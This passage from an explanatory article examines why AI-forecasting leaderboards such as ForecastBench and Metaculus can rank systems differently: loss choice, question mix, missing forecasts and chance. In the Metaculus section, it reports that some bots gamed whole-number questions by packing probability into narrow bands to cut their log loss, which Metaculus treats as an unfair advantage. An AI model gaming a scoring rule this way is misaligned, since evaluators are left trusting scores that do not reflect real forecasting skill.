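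All of these standings depend on the Brier score, and neither the institute's announcement nor Dominus's analysis includes a ranking under log loss. That ranking could differ, because half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where log loss gives far more weight than the Brier score does. Cassi's lead in adjusted Brier score was only about 0.005, so a few confident mistakes by either side could reverse the order under log loss.

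### Metaculus

Metaculus bases its tournament scores on log loss. Its head-to-head score for a yes/no question is

100 × log(probability that one side gave to what happened / probability that the other side gave to it),

so higher is better for the side on top. If the bots gave 60% to the actual outcome and the humans gave 50%, the bots score 18. The peer score makes a similar comparison with all the other entrants.

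In the spring 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots faced ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 for the bot team in the second quarter of 2025. ForecastBench and Metaculus used different losses, questions and human opponents, but both found in 2026 that the best AI systems were close to the best humans. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the choice of loss is unimportant, because neither board ranked the other's forecasts.

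Unlike ForecastBench, Metaculus also asks for whole distributions, on about a third of its questions. The choice of loss matters for these questions. Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range. Log loss would penalize these forecasts most heavily, so the bots aren't penalized for their worst forecasts.

Second, some bots learned to exploit questions whose answers must be whole numbers. Suppose the number of planes an aircraft maker delivers is equally likely to be any of ten consecutive whole numbers. One forecaster spreads the probability smoothly, and another concentrates it in bands 0.1 wide around the whole numbers. The second forecaster's density at the outcome is ten times as high, which lowers the log loss by 2.3 but improves the CRPS by less than 1%. Metaculus regards these narrow bands as an unfair advantage, because people have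 to draw their forecasts by hand, and it converts such questions to a list of separate outcomes when it notices them.

### Other reasons for a change of order

Two leaderboards can rank models differently for many reasons besides the loss, such as the mix of questions. In the Metaculus tournament, the bots averaged −2.51 on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numerical ones. If these averages had held, a tournament made up equally of yes/no and numerical questions would have put the bots slightly ahead, at about 0.5. The averages are based on small samples, so the example shows more about the effect of question mix than about the bots.

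ForecastBench gives equal weight to its two types of question, market and data. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a data question in their overall score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says the resolved questions lean towards short horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check this claim against the data.

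Changes in the question pool also make the Brier Index hard to compare over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6% between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The pool had become harder for the market, which raised the constant that the board adds back. Every entrant gets the same constant on a given date, so it affects the index values and the gaps between them but not the ranking.

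How a leaderboard treats missing forecasts can change its ranking. ForecastBench requires answers to 95% of the questions and replaces missing forecasts with 50%, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. If a forecaster averaged 0.083 on the questions they answered and missed the full 5%, their score would rise to about 0.091, an increase larger than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Metaculus ranks bots by their total peer score, so a missed question counts as an average performance. In spring 2026, the bot Preseen-Chestnut finished fifth by total score but had the second-highest average among the top ten. Another bot had an average high enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus prefers totals because a high average over few questions may be luck.

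Chance affects rankings even when every entrant answers every question. The average scores of Metaculus's top ten bots ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly the best. A long leaderboard adds the problem of multiple comparisons. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price the entrants had seen. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

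Averaging can also hide who usually wins. The Metaculus professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, yet the average scores were almost equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. A leaderboard that counted wins would put the professionals clearly ahead on the same log scores. To combine datasets, ScoringBench's main ranking averages each model's rank, which ignores the size of a win, while a second ranking averages standardised scores. The two rankings are very similar, with a correlation of about 0.97.

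Finally, the systems may have worked under different conditions. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting and when the series began, the correlation between capability and quality rose from −0.49 to +0.39 under the same loss. ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the board therefore compares improving machines with outdated forecasts from people working largely alone. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

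### What a leaderboard would have to publish

An average Brier score cannot be converted into an average log loss, so readers need each forecast and its outcome to check whether a leaderboard's ranking holds under other losses. For yes/no questions, these are enough to compute every proper loss and draw a Murphy diagram. For numerical questions, readers need the whole forecast distribution. Five quantiles do not show how the top 10% of the probability is spread, and much of the disagreement in the epidemic forecasts arose there.

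The board should also mark missing forecasts instead of silently replacing them, publish the weights of questions and categories, and list any forecasts it rejected or altered. Evaluators who use log loss often raise forecasts of 0% to a minimum to avoid infinite penalties. That minimum is part of the loss and can decide a close ranking, since the largest penalty is 4.6 with a minimum of 1% and 6.9 with a minimum of 0.1%.

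ForecastBench already publishes most of the data needed to recompute its scores. Dominus recomputed its market scores from 423,396 public forecasts, using the benchmark's open code and daily files of difficulty adjustments. Metaculus shares data with researchers who ask. ScoringBench shows many losses side by side and keeps a public history of every change, but readers would need the models' forecast distributions to compute a loss it doesn't list.

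With such data, a reader can change only the loss and keep the questions, weights and treatment of gaps fixed. Resampling the questions then shows whether the new order differs from the old one by more than chance. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so ranking them by log loss would require a matching adjustment that subtracts the market's log loss instead of its Brier score. The market prices are public too, so someone could run this test on the market questions today.
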